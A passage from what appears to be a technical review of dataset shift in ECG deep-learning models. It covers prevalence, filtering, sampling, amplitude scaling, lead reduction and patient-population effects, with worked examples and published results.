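Different shifts can produce the same dataset-level score. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 recordings, with atrial fibrillation in 80% of A's and 20% of B's. An encoder outputs a single number as its embedding, 1 for atrial fibrillation and 0 for anything else. The embedding contains no information about the machine, the patient's age or the hospital's software.

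A probe can still predict the hospital. Of the 1,000 recordings with a 1, 800 come from A, so the probe's best guess is A. Of the 1,000 with a 0, 800 come from B, so its best guess is B. It is right for 1,600 of the 2,000 recordings, or 80%, where chance would give 50%. In general, if two hospitals contribute equal numbers and have prevalences *p*_A and *p*_B, the best possible accuracy from the diagnosis alone is

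accuracy = ½ + |*p*_A − *p*_B| / 2

Neighbour agreement on the hospital also rises, from 0.5 to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, if the neighbours are random recordings with the same number. A researcher who saw only these scores could easily blame the equipment.

Differences of this size exist in real data. Mussabayeva and colleagues compared 8,888 PTB-XL recordings from the two most common devices at one site. On one device 82% of the ECGs were normal, and on the other 29% were. If the devices had contributed equal numbers of recordings, one could have guessed the device correctly 76.5% of the time from whether the ECG was normal alone.

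Prevalence cannot explain every high score, however. ECG-JEPA's neighbour agreement on the dataset was 1.00 across three datasets, and a single yes-or-no diagnosis cannot identify three datasets perfectly. Filice and colleagues also balanced the sample they drew from each dataset for their maps. Something else must separate those embeddings, possibly differences in patients, equipment or both.

### Measuring separability within a diagnosis

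The remedy follows from writing out the distribution of embeddings at one source. If *z* is the embedding and *s* the source,

*P*(*z* | *s*) = Σ_d *P*(*z* | *d*, *s*) · *P*(*d* | *s*)

The first factor describes the embeddings of patients who share a diagnosis, and the second is the prevalence of each diagnosis at the source. A difference in either factor can make two sources differ overall, but comparing only patients with the same diagnosis removes the effect of prevalence. In the example of the two hospitals, every recording with atrial fibrillation has the embedding 1 at both hospitals, so among these recordings the embedding gives the probe no information about the hospital.

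Plain accuracy would hide this result, because a probe that always predicts "A" would be right for 80% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation. Researchers therefore need to use balanced accuracy or AUROC, or equal numbers of recordings from each source within each diagnosis.

Comparing patients who share an age group and a sex as well as a diagnosis removes differences in age and sex too, but the groups quickly become small. Dividing the 1,514 PTB-XL recordings with atrial fibrillation by sex and into seven age bands would leave an average of 108 per group, and some groups would have far fewer.

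Resampling makes better use of limited data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) studied chest X-ray models whose error rates differed between racial groups. In one of its two datasets, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients, and 33% of their scans were labelled as showing fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% and 42% for the other two groups. The researchers drew new test sets, with replacement, in which the groups had matching ages and disease rates. This reduced the differences in error rates but did not eliminate them, so the mix of patients explained only part of them.

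Large differences between ECG sources have remained after similar checks. Plagwitz and colleagues matched recordings for rhythm, age and sex, and the recordings still clustered by source without any encoder. Mussabayeva and colleagues trained a probe on ECGFounder embeddings to identify the device within each diagnostic group, and its AUROC was 0.96. The unequal shares of normal ECGs therefore cannot explain the probe's result.

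Neither finding proves that the machines themselves caused the difference. In PTB-XL, the device is also correlated with the recording year, the clinic's workflow and the mix of patients, and Mussabayeva and colleagues attribute the link between device and diagnosis largely to the last two. The abnormal ECGs from each device can also include different diseases. Annotation shift can create a difference too. If hospital B labels first-degree block only when the PR interval exceeds 220 milliseconds, its patients with that label have longer intervals on average than hospital A's, and a probe could use this to tell the hospitals apart.

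### What prevalence does to a fixed classifier

Prevalence shift leaves a classifier's sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but it changes what a positive result means. The positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision, depends on how common the disease is:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients at each of two clinics:

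| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

Two out of three flagged patients have the disease at the first clinic, compared with about one in seven at the second. The encoder, the classifier, the embeddings of sick and healthy patients, and the AUROC are the same at both clinics.

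The problem is easy to correct if the prevalence is known. The odds that a patient has the disease are multiplied by the ratio of the prevalence odds at the second clinic to those at the first, here (2/98) / (20/80), or about 0.08. Odds of 2 to 1 for a flagged patient at the first clinic become 0.16 to 1 at the second, which is the same 14% probability as before. The threshold that makes the fewest errors also moves. In the four-cloud example, where the diagnoses are centred at +3 and −3, it is 0 when they are equally common and about 0.65 at 2% prevalence.

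Correcting for prevalence is valid only if the signals of sick and healthy patients have stayed the same. A noisy machine could also make a classifier flag more patients, and someone who looked only at its output might conclude that the disease had become more common. The correction would then make the probabilities worse.

### Telling the shifts apart

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a test that separates prevalence shift from changes in the images without diagnoses for the new data. It compares a reference set with a new set by the classifier's outputs and by embeddings from a separate encoder. If either differs, the method estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs and resamples the reference set to match. If the embeddings no longer differ after resampling,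 the cause was prevalence, but if they still differ, the images have changed. Prevalence has changed as well if the outputs differed before resampling and no longer do.

With 250 mammography exams, comparing model outputs detected only 25% of simulated scanner changes, while comparing embeddings from trained encoders detected at least 80%. Comparing outputs was better at detecting prevalence shifts. Encoders trained without labels were the most sensitive to subtle changes in the images, probably because training for one diagnosis encourages a network to keep mainly the information relevant to that diagnosis.

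With 1,000 images, the full method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. The researchers created these shifts by resampling X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, so the method's accuracy on ECGs is unknown. The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients. The researchers call both covariate shift, using the term more broadly than Castro and colleagues do, and recommend using metadata to tell them apart.

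Most real comparisons involve several shifts at once. Butler and colleagues consider such combinations more common than single shifts in healthcare, and the public ECG datasets support this view, since they differ in country, decade, equipment and labelling. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered combinations rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. The following table gives the signs of each shift by itself. A combination can show several of these signs, or one sign can hide another.

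| Shift | Sign in the embedding | Sign in performance | Data needed to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Sources differ even among patients with the same diagnosis, age and sex | Anything from no change to a large loss of sensitivity or specificity | The same patients recorded on both machines, or device codes within one hospital |
| Population | Sources differ overall, but not among similar patients | Overall results change, but results for each kind of patient do not | Age, sex and other characteristics of each patient |
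| Prevalence | Sources differ overall, but not within a diagnosis | PPV changes; sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not | Diagnoses made by the same criteria at each source, for a representative sample |
| Manifestation | Sources differ within a diagnosis, even on the same machine | Sensitivity or specificity changes | Severity, medication and other illnesses, with the same equipment at both sources |
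| Annotation | No embedding moves, but sources can differ among recordings with the same label | Measured results change although the classifier's output for each signal does not | Recordings from both sources, reread by the same doctors |

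## Effects of recording equipment and preprocessing

Acquisition shift can begin when staff place the electrodes. The machine then filters and digitises the voltages, an archive compresses the file, and developers process it again for their model. Each step can make one hospital's recordings differ slightly from another's, and later software cannot reverse all of the changes.

### Electrode placement

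*Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), issued jointly by three American heart associations, describes several common mistakes in placing chest electrodes. Staff often place V1 and V2 too high, which lowers the R wave in those leads by about 0.1 millivolts for each rib space they are too high and can imitate the signs of a heart attack. Placing V5 and V6 too low changes the voltages that doctors use to diagnose hypertrophy. Misplaced chest electrodes explain much of the difference in wave heights between repeat recordings of the same person.

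A clinic's habits in placing electrodes can affect all its recordings in the same way, whereas random mistakes only add noise. Some clinics attach the limb electrodes to the upper arms instead of the wrists to reduce interference from movement. One study cited in the recommendations found that electrode position along the limb affects voltages and durations, mostly in the limb leads. In 2007, it was not known whether the effect was large enough to alter routine diagnoses.

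### High-pass filters and the ST segment

The contact between skin and electrode produces a constant voltage of up to 200 millivolts, while the heart's signal is usually 3 or 4 millivolts. Breathing adds a slow drift. Machines remove both with a high-pass filter, which weakens frequencies below a chosen cut-off, often 0.05 or 0.5 Hz. The higher cut-off gives a steadier trace, but it can distort the ST segment, which doctors check for signs of a heart attack.

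At 55 beats per minute, the heartbeat repeats about 0.9 times per second, and its shape is the sum of waves at 0.9 Hz, 1.8 Hz, 2.7 Hz and so on. A simple (first-order) high-pass filter with cut-off *f*_c moves a wave of frequency *f* forward by the angle

φ = arctan(*f*_c / *f*)

With a cut-off of 0.5 Hz, the 0.9 Hz wave moves by 29 degrees, or about 90 milliseconds, while a 5 Hz wave moves by only 3 milliseconds. The waves therefore no longer add up to the original shape. With a cut-off of 0.05 Hz, the 0.9 Hz wave moves by 10 milliseconds.

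The size of the error follows from a simple approximation. Just after a short wave with area *A*, a first-order filter displaces the signal by about

offset = −2π *f*_c *A*

A triangular QRS complex 1.5 millivolts tall and 0.1 seconds wide has an area of 0.075 millivolt-seconds. After this complex, a high-pass filter offsets the ST segment by about 0.02 millivolts if its cut-off is 0.05 Hz and by about 0.2 millivolts if its cut-off is 0.5 Hz. For comparison, an ST segment raised by more than 0.1 millivolts in two adjacent leads, together with prolonged chest pain, is a classic reason for emergency treatment.

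Measurements on patients agree with this estimate. In *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography*, Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives and colleagues (2012) recorded ECGs from 45 people without symptoms, using several filter settings on one machine. The ST segment changed by a clinically significant amount in 42 of them, but only when the machine printed in real time with the 0.5 Hz cut-off. The largest changes averaged 3 millimetres on paper, or 0.3 millivolts at the usual scale. The segment rose in leads where the QRS complex points mainly down and fell where it points mainly up, as the minus sign in the formula predicts.

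Software can avoid the distortion by running the filter forwards and then backwards over the stored signal, so the phase shifts cancel. This is impossible in real time, but *An Efficient Linear Phase High-pass Filter for ECG* (Gregg, An and colleagues, 2023) describes a Philips filter that comes close, with a delay of one to two seconds. The 2007 recommendations accept a cut-off of up to 0.67 Hz for digital filters that cause no phase shift, and 0.05 Hz for ordinary filters.

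Even a high-pass filter with a 0.05 Hz cutoff introduces a small error. *Quantification of the first-order high-pass filter's influence on the automatic measurements*, a study of 1,248 patients, found an offset of −0.277 microvolts for each microvolt-second of QRS area, close to the theoretical value of −0.314.

If two hospitals use different real-time filters, the ST segments recorded from their healthy patients will differ. A classifier for heart attacks depends on that part of the signal, so the shift runs along the classifier's diagnostic direction, like the harmful shift in the four-cloud example.

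### Low-pass filters and mains hum

A low-pass filter weakens fast components, such as electrical noise from muscles, but it also flattens the QRS complex, the fastest part of the heartbeat. A notch 10 milliseconds wide behaves roughly like half a cycle of a 50 Hz wave. A first-order filter with a 150 Hz cut-off preserves 95% of that wave's height, but one with a 40 Hz cut-off preserves only 62%. *Fragmented QRS*, a review of extra spikes in the QRS complex, includes a recording that showed two spikes with a 35 Hz cut-off and three more at 150 Hz.

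Under the 2007 recommendations, the cut-off should be at least 150 Hz in adults and 250 Hz in children, and a 40 Hz cut-off invalidates any voltage measurement used for diagnosis. An earlier survey cited by Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues found that 75% of routine ECGs did not meet the recommended frequency range.

Mains electricity adds a hum to ECG recordings at 50 Hz in Germany and China and at 60 Hz in the United States and Brazil. Machines often remove it with a notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. *A wavelet-based VCG QRS loop boundaries and isoelectric coordinates detector* uses a notch 0.17 Hz wide that reduces the hum to less than a thousandth of its height, with a negligible effect on the rest of the signal. The filtering is clinically harmless, but either the leftover hum or the gap from the notch can reveal the local mains frequency. An encoder that receives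 these frequencies could separate Brazilian from German recordings on this basis alone.

### Sampling, resolution and compression

A signal with *r* samples per second can represent frequencies only up to *r*/2. PTB-XL's 500 Hz signals come from 400 Hz originals, so they contain almost nothing between 200 and 250 Hz, whereas recordings made at 500 Hz could have signal in that band. According to the 2007 recommendations, 500 samples per second are needed to keep errors in wave height to about 1% in adults.

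Digital recordings also store voltages in fixed steps. If one archive uses steps of 1 microvolt and another uses steps of 5, the difference is too small to see on a printed ECG, but a network could in principle learn that every value in the second archive is a multiple of 5. Dividing a recording by its largest value does not remove this pattern, because the values stay evenly spaced. Filtering or resampling usually blurs it.

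Archives may then compress the files. Lossless compression adds no error. The methods Kligfield and colleagues reviewed in 2007 typically made files eight to ten times smaller, with an average error of up to about 2%. The error is larger in the QRS complex than in slower parts of the heartbeat. At least one method avoids this by keeping the QRS complex at 500 samples per second and storing the rest at lower rates, but the uneven sampling creates its own pattern.

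### Measured differences between manufacturers

Modern machines also measure the signal and print a suggested diagnosis. *Comparison of automated interval measurements by widely used algorithms in digital electrocardiographs* (Kligfield, Badilini et al., 2018) compared seven of their programs, including those of GE, Philips and Schiller, on the same 800 digital ECGs. A quarter came from healthy people, and a quarter from healthy people who had taken moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens the QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). The other half came from patients with two inherited forms of long QT syndrome.

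| Measurement | Smallest and largest difference between two programs' averages, all 800 ECGs | Largest difference, healthy people | Largest difference, long QT syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 0.2 to 3.6 ms | 3.6 ms | 4.1 ms |
| QRS duration | 0.1 to 8.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 13.3 ms |
| QT interval | 0.1 to 9.3 ms | 11.3 ms | 12.8 ms |

The researchers consider these differences clinically small for a single measurement, but the differences still matter near a diagnostic limit. For example, if one program measures a QRS duration of 117 milliseconds and another measures 123, only the second exceeds the 120-millisecond limit for a bundle branch block.

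All seven programs received identical files, so the table does not show the effects of differences in electrodes, amplifiers or filters. An encoder that reads the raw signal does not use the programs' measurements, but they can still affect a model through its labels, because machines produced some of the labels in PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG.

Other models use the measurements as input. *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF* built one that detects weakly pumping hearts using measurements from machines made by the Japanese manufacturer Nihon Kohden. Its developers tested it at two other institutions that also used Nihon Kohden machines, so they do not consider it proven on other manufacturers' equipment. They note that measurements can vary even between versions of the same manufacturer's software.

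Signal voltage can also affect the durations an electrocardiograph reports. *An ECG–PPG Physiological Signal Emulator for Calibration and Validation* tested one electrocardiograph with an artificial heartbeat of constant shape at three amplitudes. The reported QRS duration rose from 82.5 milliseconds at 0.5 millivolts to 95.1 at 1 millivolt and 104.1 at 2 millivolts. Two machines with the same software but different amplification could therefore report different durations as well as different amplitudes.

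### Resampling and filtering by developers

Developers usually convert all recordings to one sampling rate and apply one band-pass filter, which combines a high-pass and a low-pass filter. *CuPID* (2025), a method for pretraining on single-lead ECGs, resamples everything to 100 samples per second. This removes most of the signal above 50 Hz, and with it the 60 Hz hum, the gap above 200 Hz in PTB-XL and much of the difference between low-pass filters. It also removes narrow notches in the QRS complex.

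Studies filter ECGs to different frequency bands. *HeartBeatAI* (2026), a system for detecting abnormal rhythms, keeps 0.5 to 45 Hz, and *FOUND-AF* (2026), a comparison of ECG foundation models for detecting atrial fibrillation, keeps 0.5 to 30 Hz. A narrow band can be enough to identify a rhythm, but the 2007 recommendations call a band of 1 to 30 Hz unacceptable for diagnostic recording because it distorts the fast and slow parts of the signal.

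Applying the same filter to every dataset reduces the differences between them only outside the filter's passband. The distortion from a real-time 0.5 Hz filter extends to about 5 Hz, which is inside every passband mentioned here, so the shared filter does not remove it. Filtering can also create a difference if developers apply it to one dataset and not another. To avoid this, *FOUND-AF* preprocessed four datasets in the same way, then resampled each recording to the rate required by the model under test.

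### Amplitude scaling

Hospitals' machines may amplify signals differently, and datasets may store voltages in different units. Developers correct for this by rescaling the signals, but they differ in how much data they rescale together. *HeartBeatAI* treats each lead of each recording separately, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (z-scoring). *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026) rescales each heartbeat to fit between 0 and 1. *CuPID* scales each dataset as a whole, and *Capturing Cardiac Cyclicity through Phase-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) calculates one average and one standard deviation per lead from the training data and applies them to every recording.

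| What gets its own scale | Constant difference in amplification between machines | Patient's absolute voltage | Relative size of the leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lead of each recording | Removed | Lost | Lost |
| Each recording, all leads together | Removed | Lost | Kept |
| Each dataset | Removed if the dataset used one machine type | Kept only relative to the dataset | Kept if all leads share a scale |
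| Nothing (fixed values from the training data) | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Absolute voltage matters for detecting hypertrophy. In a simulation from *Computational modelling of the impact of anatomical changes on ECGs*, enlarging the left ventricle raised the upward wave in V5 from 1.47 to 2.82 millivolts and deepened the downward wave in V2 from 1.57 to 2.51, so their sum rose from 3.04 to 5.33. Dividing each recording by its largest absolute value would change the sum to 1.94 for the normal heart and 1.89 for the enlarged one, assuming the largest value is the peak of one of these two waves. The strongest sign of the disease would then be lost, though a model could still use the QRS duration, which also increased in the simulation.

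Dividing each dataset by its typical voltage preserves differences between patients in the same dataset, but can create a new difference between datasets. Suppose a heart clinic and a general practice use identical machines, but voltages are 30% higher at the clinic because it treats many people with enlarged hearts. After scaling, a healthy person's 1.5-millivolt wave at the clinic has the same value as a 1.15-millivolt wave at the practice.

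Fixed values avoid this problem and lose no clinical information, but they do not correct differences in amplification. They are the better choice if the machines are well calibrated and the voltages in the files are in known units.

### Cropping, padding and redundant leads

Encoders usually expect recordings of a fixed length. The zeros that pad CODE-15%'s seven-second recordings distinguish them from longer ones, and z-scoring with the zeros included can also change the rest of the signal. A seven-second recording has 2,800 real samples out of 4,096, and a ten-second one has 4,000. If the average voltage is near zero, the padding multiplies the standard deviation by √(2,800/4,096), or 0.83, in the short recording and by 0.99 in the long one. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes every wave in the short recording about 20% taller. Cropping the zeros afterwards would not correct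 this, so developers should remove the padding before scaling.

Gregg and colleagues point out that filters with a window of a second or two work poorly at the start and end of a signal, where part of the window is empty. In a ten-second recording, this can affect a considerable share of the trace.

*FOUND-AF* excluded recordings shorter than ten seconds. Berger and colleagues did the same for a Chinese dataset with recordings of 5 to 72 seconds, and cropped the longer ones. Excluding short recordings avoids padding but changes which patients remain. Cropping loses information if the segment is too short. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* uses single-heartbeat segments of about half a second, so the irregular timing of atrial fibrillation cannot appear in any one of them.

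Some leads, by contrast, can be left out. The machine measures eight signals and calculates the other four leads (III, aVR, aVL and aVF) from leads I and II. In *Channel Efficiency in ECG-Based Multi-label Cardiac Diagnosis*, Alexandrov, Dumitrescu and colleagues compared different numbers of input channels on the Brazilian data that CODE-15% comes from. The performance of ResNet18, a common network, fell steadily as they added channels, and the eight measured signals were enough for the best result.

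### Source differences after matching and scaling

In 2023, Plagwitz and colleagues gave an early demonstration that these differences affect trained models. Their matched recordings, described earlier, still grouped by source after scaling, so differences in amplification could not explain the grouping.

They then trained two neural networks on one dataset at a time and tested them on the other two. The four tasks were to identify sex, age over 50, atrial fibrillation and first-degree atrioventricular block, again with matching as far as possible. Balanced accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar datasets every time:

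| Task | Average drop in balanced accuracy | Average on the training dataset and on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.08 | Not stated |
| Age over 50 | 0.05 | 0.70 and 0.65 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.04 | 0.80 and 0.76 |
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 0.04 | Not stated |

The drop was no larger for first-degree block than for atrial fibrillation, although the block changes the signal much less. This small test therefore gives little evidence that subtle diagnoses are affected most. Plagwitz and colleagues acknowledge that matching could not remove differences in labelling or in patient characteristics other than age and sex, so the study cannot show how much of the drop came from the recording machines.

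Other models have worked well on data from a different system. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that a model developed with data from GE's MUSE system also performed well on data from EPIPHANY, another product for storing and analysing ECGs. It cites similar results for heart failure, Parkinson's disease and complications of pregnancy. MUSE and EPIPHANY are information systems, though, so the ECGs in both may have come from the same type of recording machine.

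*Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* provides more direct evidence from models that look for signs of intermittent atrial fibrillation in ECGs with a normal rhythm. The models performed comparably at the original urban hospital, at suburban practices and at hospitals abroad, all of which used different machines. Different equipment can leave a trace in the signal without noticeably reducing accuracy.

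### Whether preprocessing changes a model's results

Berger and colleagues tested 36 encoders with random weights, one for each combination of three sampling rates, three scaling methods, two filter settings (none, or 0.5 to 40 Hz) and two network types. They trained linear probes on the embeddings and measured average AUROC on seven public benchmarks. The standard deviation of AUROC across the 18 ResNet18 encoders was 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for the vision transformer, which splits the signal into patches. Network type affected AUROC more than preprocessing did on most benchmarks. On the broad PTB-XL diagnoses, ResNet18 averaged 0.87 and the transformer 0.76.

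A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia*, also found that filtering largely left performance unchanged in models that detect a lack of blood supply to the heart. The review suggests that public data are often already clean and that the recording machines had filtered them.

These results provide little evidence about dataset shift because Berger and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset with the same preprocessing, so a probe could adapt to the effects of the preprocessing. A mismatch in preprocessing between training and testing is harder to handle. In *Cross-dataset ECG classification using deep metric learning*, Chew, Raman and Then (2026) trained a network on filtered recordings from three datasets and tested it on unfiltered recordings from a fourth. Their basic model had an accuracy of 85.7% and a macro-F1,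 the average F1 across four rhythm classes, of 0.72. Giving the classifier 30 seconds of signal instead of 10 and adding mirrored copies of the training recordings raised these to 88.3% and 0.78. The researchers propose using the longer window instead of filtering, which is useful for ECGs that exist only as printed reports.

### From twelve leads to one or two

Handheld recorders, smartwatches and adhesive patches usually record only one or two leads, but most encoders expect twelve, so developers commonly fill the missing leads with zeros. To test how well this works, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, fine-tuned seven published models on the 12-lead recordings in PTB-XL and applied them to recordings from two portable devices without further training. They also tested their own model, RELAY, which represents an ECG as a network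 of short segments and leaves out any lead the device did not record.

The handheld device records approximately lead I, and its dataset has labels for atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm. The patch corresponds to no standard lead, so the researchers tried each available input position and averaged the results. Its dataset has labels for five rhythms and types of extra heartbeat. The scores are average AUROCs:

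| Model | Treatment of missing leads | Handheld recorder | Adhesive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELAY | Left out | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| ECG-JEPA | Zeros | 0.808 | 0.704 |
| ECGFounder | Zeros | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| MERL | Zeros | 0.635 | 0.481 |
| HuBERT-ECG | Zeros | 0.612 | 0.572 |
| ECG-CPC | Zeros | 0.594 | 0.566 |
| ST-MEM | Left out, but needs to know which lead it has | 0.499 | 0.671 |
| ECGFM-KED | Zeros | 0.413 | 0.493 |

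Three of the published models scored close to or below chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on at least one device. On 12-lead hospital data, the seven models' averages were all between 0.860 and 0.897. ECG-CPC had the highest, so a good 12-lead score did not guarantee a good score on other devices. RELAY's advantage on the handheld device came from recognising normal rhythm; ECG-JEPA was slightly better at detecting atrial fibrillation (0.876 against 0.861). For the patch, ST-MEM's AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.820 depending on the position the researchers chose for the lead. A developer with no labelled patch recordings would not know which position to use.

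The devices differ from hospital machines in electrode placement, hardware and noise as well as in the number of leads. To isolate the effect of lead count, Coppola and colleagues also deleted leads from ordinary hospital recordings. With only lead I, average AUROC across 24 classification benchmarks fell by 0.121 for RELAY. For the published models, the drop ranged from 0.145 for ECG-JEPA to 0.349 for ST-MEM.

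Much of this loss comes from giving a model input unlike its training data. The remaining leads still carry enough information to avoid most of it. In a 2021 competition, the scores of models developed specifically for two leads differed by less than 2% from scores on twelve leads, though the competition covered only diagnoses that doctors make from the ECG itself.

Filling a missing lead with zeros makes it look like a detached electrode. Coppola and colleagues tested the effect of zero-filling by training versions of RELAY that differed only in how they treated missing leads. With all twelve leads, the versions' AUROCs were within 0.002 of each other. With only one or two leads, filling the missing ones with zeros in both pretraining and testing lowered AUROC by 0.056 to 0.064 compared with leaving them out. Most of the loss came from zero-filling during testing, so a model's users can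 cause it even if pretraining went well. The experiment covers one architecture, and other encoders may react differently.

Classification thresholds transferred even worse than AUROC. The researchers chose each model's threshold to give 90% specificity for atrial fibrillation on PTB-XL, then kept it for the handheld recordings. Four published models flagged almost everyone, with specificities of 0% to 6.2%, and the other three detected at most 11% of the patients with atrial fibrillation. RELAY detected 98.7% of these patients, but its specificity was 41.4%. Even the most robust model would therefore need a new threshold, and choosing one requires labelled recordings from the device.

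The comparison has some limits. RELAY's developers ran it, and they pretrained their model on 9.2 million recordings, far more than some of its competitors had. The portable datasets also cover only rhythms and extra beats, so the results for structural disease come entirely from recordings with leads deleted.

Small timing errors can also affect diagnoses that depend on intervals. *Can smartphone wireless ECGs be used to accurately assess ECG intervals* compared a handheld smartphone device with a 12-lead machine in 30 children. The PR interval differed by 15.2 milliseconds on average and the QRS duration by 9.6 milliseconds. In nine children, the PR intervals differed by more than 20 milliseconds, enough to move a borderline case across the limit for first-degree block.

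## Effects of patient populations and diagnostic labels

Two hospitals with identical machines and software can still record different ECGs because their patients' hearts differ. They can also assign different diagnoses to the same ECG, which makes the diagnoses less separable even though the embeddings are unchanged.

### Patient characteristics in the ECG

ECGs contain information that cardiologists do not traditionally read from them. In *Electrocardiographic sex index*, a network trained on patients from Wake Forest in the United States distinguished men's from women's ECGs with an AUROC of 0.947, and 0.916 on public data from elsewhere. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2026), small networks trained on frozen embeddings estimated the ages of patients at a Boston hospital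 with an average error of about eight years.

Body size also affects the ECG signal. In *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, Brody, Yogeswaran and colleagues (2026) found that their model's estimates of atrial volume were genetically correlated with body mass index, while volumes measured from scans were not. The estimates probably reflected body size as well as the atrium.

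Diseases outside the heart also change the ECG. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* lists kidney disease, cirrhosis, sepsis, anaemia, an overactive thyroid and abnormal potassium levels among the conditions that neural networks have detected from ECGs. The heart drug digitalis changes the ECG so recognisably that the Brazilian CODE-II dataset has a separate diagnostic class for it.

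The evidence on ancestry is narrower. *Towards a phenome-wide catalog of human clinical traits impacted by genetic ancestry* tested 36 health outcomes and traits in 11,166 African American patients. When it analysed both sexes together, only QRS duration varied with the share of African or European ancestry. This fits earlier findings that African Americans have shorter QRS complexes on average than European Americans. Networks can distinguish the ECGs of healthy Black and White participants, but according to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, non-genetic factors seem to explain much of that difference.

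These characteristics change the heart's electrical activity itself, so it is not an error for an encoder to represent them. Some diagnoses also depend on them. For example, the normal class in CODE-II means "within normal limits for age and sex", so the same trace can be normal for one person and abnormal for another. A classifier without information about age or sex could not always assign this label correctly.

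Age and sex usually explain only a small part of the separation between datasets. Khattak and colleagues report a mean age of 63 in PTB-XL and 54 in CODE, the large Brazilian collection that CODE-15% comes from, with interquartile ranges of 22 and 25 years respectively. If age is normally distributed in both datasets, guessing the dataset from a patient's exact age would be right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Guessing from sex alone would be right 56% of the time, because 52% of PTB-XL recordings and 40% of CODE recordings are from men.

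Khattak and colleagues also compared ethnic groups and recording devices using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. In the embeddings of one of their encoders, the distance was 0.007 between ethnic groups at the Boston hospital and 0.873 between two types of recording device in CODE. The ratio between the two distances is imprecise because they calculated both on t-SNE maps, which exaggerate clusters, and the comparisons involved different patients. However, the clusters shrank when they aligned the devices' frequency spectra, so the equipment caused at least some of the separation.

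### Hospital patients, primary care and volunteers

Patients of similar age can differ greatly in health. The following figures from Khattak and colleagues show how much this depends on where a collection comes from:

| Collection | Setting | Mean age | Deaths within five years, where follow-up was long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Hospital | 64 | 35% |
| Vanderbilt, Tennessee | Hospital | 59 | 26% |
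| CODE, Brazil | Mostly primary care | 54 | 9% |
| UK Biobank | Volunteers | 65 | 0.4% |

The British volunteers were slightly older than the Boston patients, but far fewer of them died. UK Biobank recruited 500,000 people aged 40 to 69, and those who returned for heart scans may be healthier still. Among their ECGs, 1.8% showed atrial fibrillation. The rate in CODE-II was 1.9%, and half of its recordings were normal. *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* (Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) covered three US health systems, and 32% of its patients had atrial fibrillation. That study included only people who had needed an ultrasound scan of the heart, and it counted atrial fibrillation as an accompanying illness even if the ECG did not show it.

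Comparing only embeddings of ECGs with the same diagnostic label does not remove such differences. Hospital patients without atrial fibrillation often have heart failure, an old heart attack or kidney disease, while most volunteers without it are healthy. An encoder that detects signs of those illnesses will separate the two groups even though they share the label "no atrial fibrillation".

The mix of patients also affects how good a model appears to be. One of Khattak and colleagues' encoders predicted age with an average error of 5.9 years in UK Biobank and 7.4 to 8.0 years in four other collections. They attribute the better result partly to the narrow age range of UK Biobank's volunteers. In a group aged 60 to 70, for example, always guessing 65 gives an error of at most five years. The same encoder was worse at predicting death within five years in UK Biobank, where very few of the volunteers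 had died, than in CODE (AUROC 0.68 versus 0.82).

### A model of the left atrium in three cohorts

Brody and colleagues tested how well a model trained on volunteers works elsewhere. The model estimates the size and function of the left atrium from an ECG, because an enlarged or weak atrium often precedes atrial fibrillation and stroke. They used 48,300 UK Biobank participants with an ECG and an MRI scan from the same day, training on 45% of them and testing on 50%. On the test set, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.50 for the atrium's largest and smallest volumes and 0.40 for its ejection fraction, the share of its blood that leaves with each beat.

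They then applied the model without retraining to two American cohorts. The Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) recruited adults aged 45 to 84 from four ethnic groups, none with known cardiovascular disease. The Cardiovascular Health Study (CHS) recruited people aged 65 and older, mostly in 1989–90. In MESA, the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.34. CHS had no comparable atrial measurements, so the model's accuracy there is unknown.

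Part of the drop in performance in MESA may come from the reference measurements. Software measured the atria in UK Biobank, while people traced the atria by hand in MESA, on scans made with different settings. The model was trained to reproduce the software's measurements, so it could disagree with the MESA values even when its estimates were accurate.

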